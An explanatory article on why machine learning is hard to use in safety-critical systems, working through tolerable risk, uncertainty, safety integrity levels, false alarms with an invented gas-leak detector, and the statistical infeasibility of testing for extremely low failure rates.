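# Why machine learning is hard to use in safety-critical decisions

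## What makes a decision safety-critical, and why machine learning struggles with it

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, radiotherapy machines, car brakes and the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. Engineers traditionally build the software in such systems from written rules, which other engineers can read, compare with a specification and test. In machine learning, a training program instead adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs fit a collection of examples. A part of a system built this way is called a learned component.

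Engineers want learned components for tasks that nobody can write adequate rules for, such as identifying every pedestrian in every camera image. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car's perception system had switched between classifying her as a "vehicle", a "bicycle" and an "unknown object", which delayed the braking. The case appears in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering.

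### Harm, risk and tolerable risk

*Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines the basic terms. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, so a rare, catastrophic reactor meltdown and a common, usually moderate car crash can be compared on one scale. Tolerable risk is the level of risk that society accepts in a given setting. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe system can still have hazards.

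The tolerable level of risk depends on the setting. The National Academies point out that it differs for the same aircraft in commercial and military use, and that the Wright brothers accepted dangers no airline passenger would. Commercial jets had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights in 2022, or one fatal accident in about 25,000 years of daily flying. A machine learning component in a cockpit becomes part of a system that is already that safe.

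Software can be safety-critical even when a person makes the final decision. *“State of the art” for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen et al., 2024), a study for Norway's offshore safety regulator, counts advisory, planning and condition-monitoring software among "safety-related systems" because wrong information can lead an operator to a wrong decision and so to an accident. For example, if a model wrongly predicts that a corroded pipe will be safe for another year, an engineer may delay repairing it, and people may die.

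### Training minimises an average

Training starts from $m$ past examples. Each has an input $x_i$, such as a camera image or a set of sensor readings, and a known right answer $y_i$. The model $h$ turns the input into an output $h(x_i)$, and its parameters, which can number in the billions, fix what that output is. A loss function $L$ assigns a number to the distance between the output and the right answer. The training program then changes the parameters, step by step, to lower the average loss:

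$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(h(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Machine-learning researchers call this quantity the "empirical risk". The name is unfortunate, because the formula includes neither the probability nor the severity of an injury.

The training data contains only past examples. Developers hope that new cases will resemble them closely enough for the model's low average loss to carry over. Theorems do bound the loss on new cases, but the National Academies note that they rest on assumptions that don't hold in practice. In one experiment the National Academies describe, a drone trained by trial and error beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily beat the drone.

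Even when the inputs resemble the training data, an average can hide the error that matters. In an invented example, two models estimate the pressure in a tank 100 times, and the loss is the square of the error in bar. Model A is wrong by 1 bar every time, so its average loss is $100 \times 1^2 / 100 = 1$. Model B is exactly right 99 times and reads 10 bar too low once, so its average loss is $10^2 / 100 = 1$. The two models are therefore equal by the training criterion. An engineer can allow for model A's errors by leaving a margin of 2 bar, but that margin doesn't cover model B's one error, which could make the pressure look normal in a tank that is close to bursting.

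Squaring the errors already gives large errors extra weight. If the loss were the absolute error instead, model A would score 1 and model B 0.1, so minimizing the loss would select model B, the dangerous one.

People affected by a decision seldom care how reliable such decisions are on average. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of a patient who wants to know how reliable a test result is for her, not for patients in general. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) concludes that when a diagnostic model will be used on only a handful of patients, its maximum error matters more than its average error.

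### Chance and ignorance

Uncertainty about an answer can come from chance in the world, which is called aleatory uncertainty, or from lack of knowledge, which is called epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference by asking whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would put both at fifty-fifty, but could settle the second question with a dictionary. More data or better theory can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but more data does not remove aleatory uncertainty.

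The line between the two is less sharp than these definitions suggest. Readings that look like noise with one sensor may become predictable with a second. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show this with two overlapping classes that separate once the data include an extra feature. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), written from a statistical perspective, traces disagreement about which uncertainty can be reduced to disagreement about what counts as knowledge. According to the review *Machine Learning* (2025), researchers in the field usually take reducible uncertainty to mean only uncertainty about the model's parameters after training, which a larger training set would shrink. This leaves out uncertainty about whether the training set describes the right conditions at all, which is more worrying for safety.

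Whether doubt comes from ignorance or from chance matters when a person can learn more before deciding. A doctor can order another scan, and a plant operator can shut down and investigate. These steps are much more useful when the doubt comes from ignorance than when it comes from chance. Many Bayesians, who express all uncertainty as probability, think the distinction often doesn't matter to a decision-maker, because a person forced to choose needs only the overall probability. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept this for forced choices but reply that many choices are not forced.

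### Why a low average is not yet safety

*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) defines safety as reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of outcomes severe enough to count as harms. Risk applies when we know the distribution of outcomes and can calculate the expected loss, and epistemic uncertainty applies when we don't know the distribution or know only part of it. Lowering the average loss addresses risk but not epistemic uncertainty.

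Machine learning struggles with safety-critical decisions for several reasons. The training examples may come from different conditions than those the system will meet, and nobody may know how different. Even when the conditions match, the examples may not include improbable situations. The model's behavior in those situations depends on assumptions built into its form, because no data constrain it. A deployed system also meets a finite number of cases, sometimes very few, so its actual losses can be far higher than the long-run average that the theory describes. Finally, the usual loss functions measure a distance between numbers rather than the deaths and injuries that safety is concerned with.

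The loss function can be changed to weight a missed explosion a million times more heavily than a false alarm, so that the average reflects the difference. This addresses the complaint about deaths and injuries without abandoning the principle. It does little for situations missing from the training data, because a weight of a million on a case that never occurs there adds nothing to the sum, and the model's behaviour in that case remains a guess.

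Varshney and Alemzadeh think a low average loss is enough for some applications, which they call data products, such as advertising placement, media recommendation and spam filters. They contrast these with surgical robots, self-driving cars, medical treatment and parole decisions. A company that recommends films can train on billions of data points, try two versions of its model on live users and measure average performance over millions of clicks. Its errors do little harm, and it has little uncertainty about how well the model works. Varshney had earlier called the consequential applications Type A and the others Type B, and observed that severe harm and poor knowledge tend to occur together. There are surely exceptions, but this pattern explains why methods that did so well on the web do not transfer easily to safety-critical decisions.

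Whether a decision is safety-critical depends on what counts as harm. Varshney and Alemzadeh treat loan approval as safety-critical, but not the choice to show someone an advertisement that steers them towards a worse-paid job, because they regard that harm as delayed and hypothetical. The National Academies use "safety" only for physical harm to people, property or the environment, which also excludes decisions about loans and parole.

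Since 2015, Norwegian petroleum rules have defined risk as the consequences of an activity with their associated uncertainty. Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), who work for the country's offshore safety regulator, defend this definition against the narrower practice of considering only probabilities and consequences. They argue that the narrower practice suits stable, well-known processes with good records of past incidents, and that AI in the petroleum industry has no such records.

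### Three difficulties that make each other worse

In 2018 researchers at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial installations, put the practical problem in a compact form. Agrell, Eldevik and colleagues wrote a conference paper on the pitfalls of machine learning for tail events, meaning outcomes far from the usual range, which are rare and often severe. Their central complaint was that most methods find correlations, and a safety measure based on a correlation may fail to affect the outcome it is meant to prevent. The company's position paper, by Agrell, Hafver and colleagues (2018), in *AI + Safety*, then drew three challenges from that work:

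- High stakes lower the tolerance for wrong predictions.
- Critical consequences often come from tail events, for which data are scarce, so predictions are uncertain and less accurate.
- Models that fit complex data well are often opaque: people cannot follow their workings well enough to predict or check their outputs. This makes the models less falsifiable, and a decision-maker has less reason to trust them.

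A claim is falsifiable if a possible observation could show it wrong. For example, one contrary reading would refute the claim that pressure in a sealed tank rises with temperature. A neural network with millions of parameters produces an output for every input, but it does not provide a general statement that an engineer could try to refute. When it errs on one input, the engineer learns little about where else it will err.

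The position paper uses golf to illustrate the problem of scarce data. The researchers simulated 8,500 shots from a professional tournament, enough to train a model that advises players which club to use. They then moved the simulation to the moon. The pitching wedge, which sends the ball steeply upwards, gives the shortest shot on Earth but the longest on the moon, where there is almost no air to act on the ball's spin. A model trained on the Earth data would rank the clubs in reverse order, and another million shots on Earth would not help. A physical equation of the ball's flight gives the right answer, which is why DNV wants to combine learned models with knowledge of causes.

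Any one of the three difficulties might be manageable alone. A film recommender can be opaque because its mistakes do little harm and plentiful feedback exposes them. Testing can justify trust in a component that must almost never fail if its dangerous cases happen daily. For a simple formula that deals with a rare event, inspecting the reasoning behind it can justify some trust.

In a high-hazard plant, several obstacles to using machine learning occur together. Engineers can tolerate little error, so they need strong evidence about how a model behaves in accidents, the situations that supply the least data. Many different models can make the same predictions about ordinary operation, where the data lie, but different predictions about an accident. If the model is opaque, an engineer cannot easily inspect it to tell which of these models the training has produced. Good safety work makes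 the shortage of data worse, because each accident that engineers prevent leaves the training set with one fewer example.

The 2018 statement is an argument, not a measurement, and it comes from DNV, a company that sells assurance. DNV's project page for *Probabilistic machine learning for safety-critical applications* mentions "significant market potential". Agreement from people without that commercial interest is therefore some evidence for the statement.

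### Two engineering cultures

The National Academies reached similar conclusions in 2025, based on the state of knowledge at the end of 2024. Learned components are statistical and always somewhat wrong. Nobody can trust them on inputs that the training data do not cover, and their internals are hard to understand. The committee also described two problems that are not on the DNV list. First, even defining "covered" is hard for images or laser scans, because every input differs from every other in thousands of pixels. Second, an attacker can exploit the model's sensitivity to tiny changes. In one published example, an alteration invisible to the eye made an image classifier label a school bus an ostrich.

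The committee's main finding was that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have "different methods, standards, and cultures" and interact very little. A safety engineer begins with the possible harms, estimates how probable and severe each one is, and changes the design until the risk is tolerable. A written specification states what each component must do. A machine-learning researcher typically begins with a dataset and tries to raise a component's score on it. The training examples, such as labelled pictures, serve as the specification, so nobody can check the component against a written requirement.

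The National Academies compare 97 percent accuracy on a standard image-recognition test with an error rate of one in a billion, which they give as a common baseline for safety-critical systems. They conclude that existing learning methods alone cannot close this gap. Their committee therefore wants engineers to design the whole system on the assumption that its learned components will make errors.

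Field evidence supports the cultural part of the diagnosis, though it comes from one regulator in one industry. In audits and meetings, Lootz and colleagues met developers and managers who did not know that Norwegian rules require companies to qualify new technology before using it. They also met AI developers who understood major-accident risk well, so the gap is not universal. Commercial pressure widens the gap. The chief executive of a large operating company told the regulator that the biggest risk with AI was not using it.

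The petroleum industry became safer partly by investigating its accidents and near misses, but it has not begun to do this for AI. In *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry*, an interview in the journal of the regulator Havtil, Lootz says that companies have reported no AI incidents and that no criteria exist for reporting them.

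## Setting how often the system may fail

Before deciding whether to trust a learned component, an engineer needs a limit on how often it may fail. That limit depends on the accidents a failure could cause. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes how analysts ideally set it. They model the whole plant or aircraft, with the computer's failure rate as a parameter, and work out how low that rate must be for the plant or aircraft to meet its safety goal.

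### From tolerable accidents to a target

A hypothetical company runs 200 chemical plants, each of which has one dangerous gas leak every ten years on average. At each plant, a learned component checks the gas sensors once a minute and classifies the reading as normal or as a leak. If it reports a leak, the plant shuts down automatically. The company and its regulator have agreed to tolerate one missed leak per plant in 10,000 years.

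For such a system the natural measure is the probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that a protective system fails to act when a danger arises. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, a page from a maker of industrial controls, gives the formula. It divides the tolerable rate of hazardous events, $h$, by the rate of demands, $d$:

$$\text{PFD} = \frac{h}{d} = \frac{1/10{,}000 \text{ per year}}{1/10 \text{ per year}} = 10^{-3}$$

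The invented detector may therefore miss at most one leak in 1,000. The 200 plants together have 20 leaks a year, so a detector that just meets the target will miss one about every 50 years. If the company halved the number of leaks, it could keep the same accident frequency with a detector that misses two leaks in 1,000.

The invented target is realistic. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reports the same figure, $10^{-3}$ per demand, for the software-based system that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain.

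Other systems need different measures. A flight-control computer runs continuously, so a failure rate per hour suits it better. The requirement for a key computer in a US air traffic control system was at most three seconds of downtime a year. Littlewood and Strigini point out that choosing a measure takes judgment. They note that flight controls are most likely to fail dangerously at take-off and landing, so a limit per flight may make more sense than one per hour.

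IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts targets for how often a system may fail into four safety integrity levels (SILs). *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop by the industry group The 61508 Association, lists the bands for systems that act on demand, and a poster by the instrument maker PR electronics lists the hourly bands. According to the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, the hourly bands apply when a system is called on more than once a year.

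| Level | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | Low demand: factor by which the system reduces risk | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to below $10^{-4}$ | over 10,000, up to 100,000 | $10^{-9}$ to below $10^{-8}$ |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to below $10^{-3}$ | over 1,000, up to 10,000 | $10^{-8}$ to below $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to below $10^{-2}$ | over 100, up to 1,000 | $10^{-7}$ to below $10^{-6}$ |
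| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to below $10^{-1}$ | over 10, up to 100 | $10^{-6}$ to below $10^{-5}$ |

The two sets of probabilities differ by a factor of 10,000, which is close to the 8,760 hours in a year. A system that faces one demand a year and fails on one demand in 10,000 produces roughly one dangerous failure in $10^8$ hours. The invented detector, at exactly $10^{-3}$, is at the strict end of SIL 2. The National Academies suggest SIL 1 for traffic lights and SIL 4 for an aircraft's electronic flight controls.

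These targets cover the whole safety function, from the sensor to the valve that closes. The 61508 Association works through an example with three pressure sensors, a logic computer and two shut-off valves. The total probability of failure on demand is $1.29 \times 10^{-3}$, of which the valves account for $1.05 \times 10^{-3}$. More realistic assumptions, mainly that yearly tests miss some faults, raise the total to $3.39 \times 10^{-3}$. With those valves, the gas-leak system would miss its target of $10^{-3}$ even if the learned component never made an error. For simplicity, the invented example assumes the sensors and valves never fail and allots the entire $10^{-3}$ to the learned component.

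It isn't obvious that a probability of failure makes sense for software. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) notes that IEC 61508 sets no explicit numerical requirement for software. The standard's numerical requirements concern random hardware failures. It classes software failures as "systematic" because a faulty program fails every time it receives the same triggering input. Littlewood calls this distinction very misleading. The fault may be deterministic, but nobody knows when the triggering input will next arrive, so the operator still faces an uncertain sequence of failures.

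Littlewood's argument also applies to a trained model with fixed parameters. The model may misclassify a certain pattern of sensor values every time, but how often that pattern occurs depends on the weather and the chemical process. A failure probability is therefore meaningful, but only for stated operating conditions. The same detector could miss one leak in 1,000 at one plant and one in 10 at another.

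### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

The best-known limit for a continuously working system comes from aviation. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US regulator, allows a "failure condition", such as the loss of a particular control function, to occur less often the more severe it is. A major condition, which significantly reduces safety margins, should have a probability of about $10^{-5}$ per flight hour or less. The figure is $10^{-7}$ for a hazardous condition, which could kill a small number of people, and $10^{-9}$ for a catastrophic one, which normally means a lost aircraft and many deaths.

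The last figure has a fairly rough origin. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces it to the claim that aircraft systems caused a tenth of accidents, or about four accidents per 10 million hours. To improve on that rate, the rule-makers set a goal of fewer than one per 10 million hours for all systems together. They then assumed that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and divided $10^{-7}$ by 100 to get $10^{-9}$.

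Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, at a limit of one failure per billion flight hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has a chance of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over 30 years. This corresponds to roughly 100 million flight hours, or 3,300 hours a year for each aircraft. They consider the limit reasonable because each aircraft has many safety-critical systems. If all 100 conditions were exactly at the limit, the expected number of catastrophic failures in the same fleet over those 30 years would be about ten. The intended result, according to European guidance reproduced by the training firm Sassofia (2024), is that nobody expects the failure during the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type.

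The FAA does not accept a calculated probability as sufficient evidence, because the analysis behind it is uncertain. It also wants applicants to show that no single failure leads to catastrophe. On a natural reading, this rules out a design in which one wrong output from a learned component could bring down the aircraft, however low the component's measured error rate.

### From hours to decisions

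A test of a learned component usually counts wrong outputs, not failures per hour, so the engineer has to convert the limit. Suppose the component makes $K$ decisions an hour for $t$ hours, each decision has the same probability $p$ of being wrong, and a single wrong decision counts as a failure of the system. If errors are independent, the chance that all $Kt$ decisions are right is $(1-p)^{Kt}$, which is very nearly $e^{-Ktp}$ when $p$ is small. The chance $P$ of at least one failure is then $1 - e^{-Ktp}$, and solving for $p$ gives:

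$$p = \frac{-\ln(1-P)}{Kt}$$

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* applies this formula to a flight computer that handles ten inputs a second and may fail with probability $10^{-9}$ during a ten-hour flight. The computer makes $10 \times 3{,}600 \times 10 = 360{,}000$ decisions, so each may be wrong with a probability of only about $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$. If the limit were $10^{-9}$ per hour instead of per flight, the allowed probability per decision would be ten times higher, about $2.8 \times 10^{-14}$.

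Neither figure is a sensible accuracy requirement for a camera system that looks for pedestrians. Getting one of the ten images in a second wrong rarely causes a crash, and errors are not independent, because successive images are almost the same. If every error lasted for 100 images and each run of errors counted as one failure, the permitted share of wrong images would be about a hundred times larger, but still far too small to observe in any ordinary test set.

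### False alarms

The gas-leak detector takes 525,600 readings a year at each plant, and nearly all of them are normal. Specificity is the share of normal readings that a detector correctly passes as normal. With a specificity of 99.9 percent, the detector wrongly reports a leak on one normal reading in 1,000, which gives about 526 false shutdowns per plant a year. (This assumes that the plant restarts at once. In practice false alarms would probably come in clusters, with fewer but longer shutdowns.)

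A detector that catches 99.9 percent of leaks meets its target for misses, but classifying only 99.9 percent of normal readings correctly would cause far too many false shutdowns. To limit these to one per plant a year, the company needs a false-alarm probability of about $1.9 \times 10^{-6}$ per reading. This is about 500 times stricter than the limit on missed leaks, purely because there are so many more opportunities for a false alarm.

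Because leaks are rare, almost all alarms are also false. In ten years a plant has one real leak and about 5,256 false alarms, so the chance that a given alarm is real is about 1 in 5,000. An engineer might not discover this from a test, because on a test set of 1,000 leaks and 1,000 normal readings, the same detector would look almost perfect, with 999 correct alarms and one false one.

Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. If each leak shows up in one reading, a detector that never raises an alarm misses every leak but is wrong only once in 5,256,000 readings.

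Noren, Meldau and Ellenius (2025), in *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition*, warn about both problems in pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects. They write that test results can be too optimistic when the test set has an unrealistic class balance or lacks difficult positive cases. The gas-leak detector's test would have the second problem if its 1,000 leaks were all large and obvious.

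### How costs determine the threshold

Many models can output a probability of a leak in place of a plain yes or no. The engineer then has to choose the probability at which the plant shuts down. Let $q$ be the probability of danger, $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of an unnecessary shutdown and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of a missed leak, and treat a justified shutdown as free. Continuing to operate has an expected cost of $q\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Shutting down has an expected cost of $(1-q)\,C_{\text{false}}$. Shutting down is cheaper when

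$$q > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If missing a fault is 10,000 times as bad as a false shutdown, the plant should shut down whenever the probability of a fault exceeds 1/10,001, or about $10^{-4}$. It should therefore shut down even when the model gives a 99.98 percent chance that nothing is wrong.

The same cost ratio makes the 526 false shutdowns a year easier to justify. Over ten years there are 5,256 of them, while the one leak the detector catches in that time would have cost as much as 10,000 shutdowns. A company that accepted this ratio would keep the detector if it could not get a better one. If a miss cost only 1,000 times as much as a shutdown, the company would be better off without the detector. A manager who finds the shutdowns intolerable is in effect disputing the ratio, and it is better to discuss the ratio openly than to let someone raise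 the threshold without telling anyone.

When the threshold is low, the decision depends on differences between very small probabilities. The plant should keep running at a probability of 0.00005 and stop at 0.0002. A display with one decimal place would show both as 0.0 percent, and confusing them hardly changes the average loss that the model was trained to minimize.

The engineer also cannot easily tell which of the two is right. Before anyone looks at the sensors, the chance that a particular reading coincides with the start of a leak is 1 in 5,256,000. For the reading to raise that chance to $10^{-4}$, it has to be about 500 times more likely during a leak than in normal operation. Estimating that ratio takes good knowledge of how leaks appear on the sensors, but the data lack examples of leaks.

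Better knowledge of the costs would help only a little. If the ratio is anywhere between 1,000 and 100,000, the threshold is between about $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-5}$, which is small in any case. Noren and colleagues favor cost-sensitive targets because such targets bring a model's measured performance closer to its practical value. But with a threshold that minimizes cost, the detector may still miss more than one leak in 1,000. If it does, the company has to lower the threshold further and accept more false alarms, or find a better detector.

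### Is 97 percent far from one in a billion?

The National Academies' comparison of 97 percent image accuracy with an error rate of $10^{-9}$ has several problems. The committee calls 97 percent the best performance today, but its source is a 2019 paper on a model called EfficientNet. The units are a bigger problem. The 3 percent error rate is a share of images, while the committee gives $10^{-9}$ without a unit, and the aviation limit with the same value is a rate per flight hour. Dividing one by the other gives a factor of 30 million, which doesn't measure anything. An image test also counts harmless mistakes, such as confusing two breeds of dog, as errors.

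The comparison needs a common unit, here catastrophes per hour. A system that classifies ten images a second with a 3 percent error rate makes 1,080 mistakes an hour. A model with a thousand times fewer errors would still make about one. If only one mistake in a million led to a catastrophe, there would be about $10^{-6}$ catastrophes an hour, a thousand times the aviation limit. So the committee's practical conclusion still holds. Engineers cannot meet such a limit through classifier accuracy alone, and the rest of the system has to prevent most errors from causing harm.

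Some safety-critical uses are closer to being achievable than others. The gas-leak detector needs to catch 99.9 percent of leaks, and the best models come close to that score on easy tasks such as reading handwritten digits. For a protective system that seldom has to act, the target itself is less of a difficulty than showing that the system meets it on real leaks while keeping false alarms rare.

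Models have also improved greatly since 2019, but their best performance has improved more than their consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and variants, their average fell to 85.8 percent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. Part of such a drop is expected when several answers must all be correct, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89 percent of the time.

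Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. This matters for safety because interpreting camera images is one of the main reasons to use learned components. Kelly and colleagues contrast these failures with the models' successes in advanced mathematics, including computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. So an engineer can't infer from a model's most impressive result that it will be reliable on a simple task.

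The exam probably overstates how often these models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts. The exam also tests general-purpose language models, and a detector built for one kind of sensor might be more consistent. Still, if each question were a demand on a protective system, a failure rate of 2 to 4 percent on the exam would fall in the SIL 1 band, and the gas-leak target is 20 to 40 times stricter.

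### Safe enough compared with what?

All of these calculations start from a frequency of accidents that someone has declared tolerable. Regulators usually choose that frequency on society's behalf and, as Littlewood notes, weigh benefits against costs. They can make the choice in at least three ways.

Engineers can divide an absolute target, such as $10^{-3}$ per demand or $10^{-9}$ per hour, among components, so a supplier knows before starting work what its component must achieve. The target also does not loosen when the technology is difficult or current practice is poor. The main objection to an absolute target is that it is set without regard to what the new system would replace. Suppose the plants' existing detector misses one leak in 50 and a learned one would miss one in 500. The learned detector fails a target of one in 1,000, yet rejecting it would leave the plants with ten times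 as many missed leaks. The National Academies also warn that setting tolerable risk too low can hold back innovation.

English law requires companies to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the cost of a further measure would be out of proportion to the risk it would remove. This duty can continue after a system has met an absolute target. If a leak detector already meets its target of $10^{-3}$ and a cheap extra sensor would halve the number of missed leaks, the target gives the company no reason to buy the sensor, but English law probably requires it to.

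The weakness is that someone must estimate how much risk each measure removes. Engineers can do this fairly well for a thicker pipe wall, but often can't for another round of training, because the new data may reduce errors in normal operation and increase them during leaks. The company that would pay for the measure also has an interest in a low estimate. The standard doesn't eliminate numerical targets, because according to Ladkin (2008), the British safety regulator uses IEC 61508 to judge whether a safety-critical system has met it.

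The third possibility is to accept a system that does better than the people who now do the job. Littlewood and Strigini make a good case for this using the example of robotic surgery. Human surgeons fail fairly often, so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the present risk, and it could operate in situations where a surgeon can't. More patients would die if hospitals had to wait for a robot that fails only once in a billion hours.

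Elsewhere, the human standard is much harder to beat than it sounds. American drivers, including drunk and tired ones, cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a company's cars must drive an enormous number of miles to show that they are safer. In a cockpit or a chemical plant, conventional automation already handles much of the operation, so a new system should be compared with the best existing one, whether or not that includes a human.

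A more serious objection is that human operators and a model can fail equally often on average but in different patterns. Two hundred operators make different mistakes on different days, while two hundred copies of one model make the same mistake whenever the same conditions arise. A cold spell that disturbs the sensors in an unfamiliar way could therefore leave every plant in the company without protection in the same week.

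## Showing by testing that the failure rate is met

Suppose a supplier delivers a gas-leak detector for the invented company's 200 plants and believes it misses at most one leak in 1,000. The most direct way to check is to test the detector on real leaks and count the misses.

### The rule of three

Assume that the detector misses each leak with the same unknown probability $p$, independently of the others. It then catches all of $n$ leaks with probability $(1-p)^n$. A detector that is too unreliable could manage this by luck, and engineers commonly want the chance of such luck to be at most 5 percent. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and solving for $n$ gives

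$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Turned round, this is the rule of three: after $n$ trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure probability is about $3/n$. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The hypothetical detector therefore has to catch about 3,000 leaks in a row. The 200 plants have 20 leaks a year between them, so the test would take 150 years. If the detector misses one leak, the test needs about 4,700 leaks in total, which would take 237 years.

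The 95 percent means that a detector worse than the target would have failed the test at least 95 percent of the time. It is not the probability that the detector meets the target. Good detectors often fail the test too. One that exactly meets the target will miss at least one of the 3,000 leaks 95 percent of the time, and one ten times better than required will do so about a quarter of the time.

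Weaker claims are within reach. If the plants' existing detector misses one leak in 50, the company needs only 150 leaks without a miss, or seven and a half years, to show that the new one is better. False alarms are easier still, because every normal reading is a trial. To show that the detector raises fewer than one false alarm per plant a year, the company needs about 1.6 million normal readings without an alarm, and the 200 plants produce that many in six days. (Six days in July would of course reveal nothing about how the detector behaves in frost.)

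Testing can in principle show that a system meets a target of one failure in 1,000. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues describe such a case, the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The original requirement was one failure in 10,000 demands, but the nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported it. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. The regulators accepted that figure because of the quality of the development work and an extensive analysis of the code. Statistical testing supported it with high confidence only after they had licensed the reactor. The testers could present the software with representative demands instead of waiting for thousands of real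 reactor emergencies. The gas company could do the same only if someone could produce realistic leaks, for instance by simulation.

### A billion hours

For the strictest targets, testing would take too long even with many copies of the system running at once. The limit for Butler and Finelli's flight computer is about one failure in $10^{10}$ hours. If engineers run $n$ copies at once, the expected wait for the first failure is $10^{10}/n$ hours. This is 1.1 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000. Butler and Finelli add that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. A single failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

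They find an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but can process each one quickly. If a system gets one input a month and testing one input takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. The invented detector is close to this case, since a computer could run it through 3,000 recorded leaks in a few minutes, but the company doesn't have the recordings.

### Why fixing bugs does not rescue the case

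When a program fails in testing, developers find the fault, repair it and continue, so the program improves during the test. Statisticians have built "reliability growth models" that extrapolate this improvement, and a developer might hope to use one to claim a very low failure rate without observing it.

Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98 percent of its inputs after the first repair, on 11 percent after the second and on 0.08 percent after the sixth. A line fitted to the logarithms of these rates implies that each repair makes failures about four times rarer. On that trend, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the flight computer's limit of $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$ per input. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only once in about $10^{14}$ inputs, which would take 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. For the other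 five programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

The result doesn't depend much on the particular model. The last bug that must be fixed causes failures at a rate just above the target, so finding it takes roughly as long as showing that the target is met.

Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns in the test records of a real command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They attribute this to differences in how often faults cause trouble. Testers find and remove the frequent ones early. The remaining faults are hard to find, and removing them improves the program very little. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

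A repair can also introduce a new fault, with no limit on how severe it might be. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to gain confidence in a repair is to see the program run for a long time afterwards without failing. This problem is probably worse for learned components, since retraining can change a model's output for any input.

### What a clean record predicts

Suppose a program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, and an assessor has no other reason to think it good or bad. Littlewood and Strigini calculate the chance that it will run for another $t$ hours without failing:

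$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 99 percent chance of running another 10 hours without failure, a 50 percent chance of running another 1,000, and a 10 percent chance of running another 9,000. A clean record therefore supports confident predictions only about periods much shorter than itself. The assessor would have to see a billion hours without failure to have even odds that the next billion will also be free of failures. The way the formula represents ignorance is debatable, but no reasonable alternative closes a gap of several orders of magnitude.

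A supplier's reputation adds only limited evidence that its next system will be good enough. If a development method has produced $n$ successful systems out of $n$, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one a $(n+1)/(n+2)$ chance of success. After five successes out of five, there is still a one in seven chance that the sixth system falls short, even if the sixth project resembles the other five.

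Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, about 20 years after first submitting it. They thought its basic message still held, and noted that some requirements had become stricter without matching progress in ways to check them. For example, the protection system of a proposed British reactor was required to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for Sizewell B's. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but the doubt was now whether the simulation and the program that marks the answers were right.

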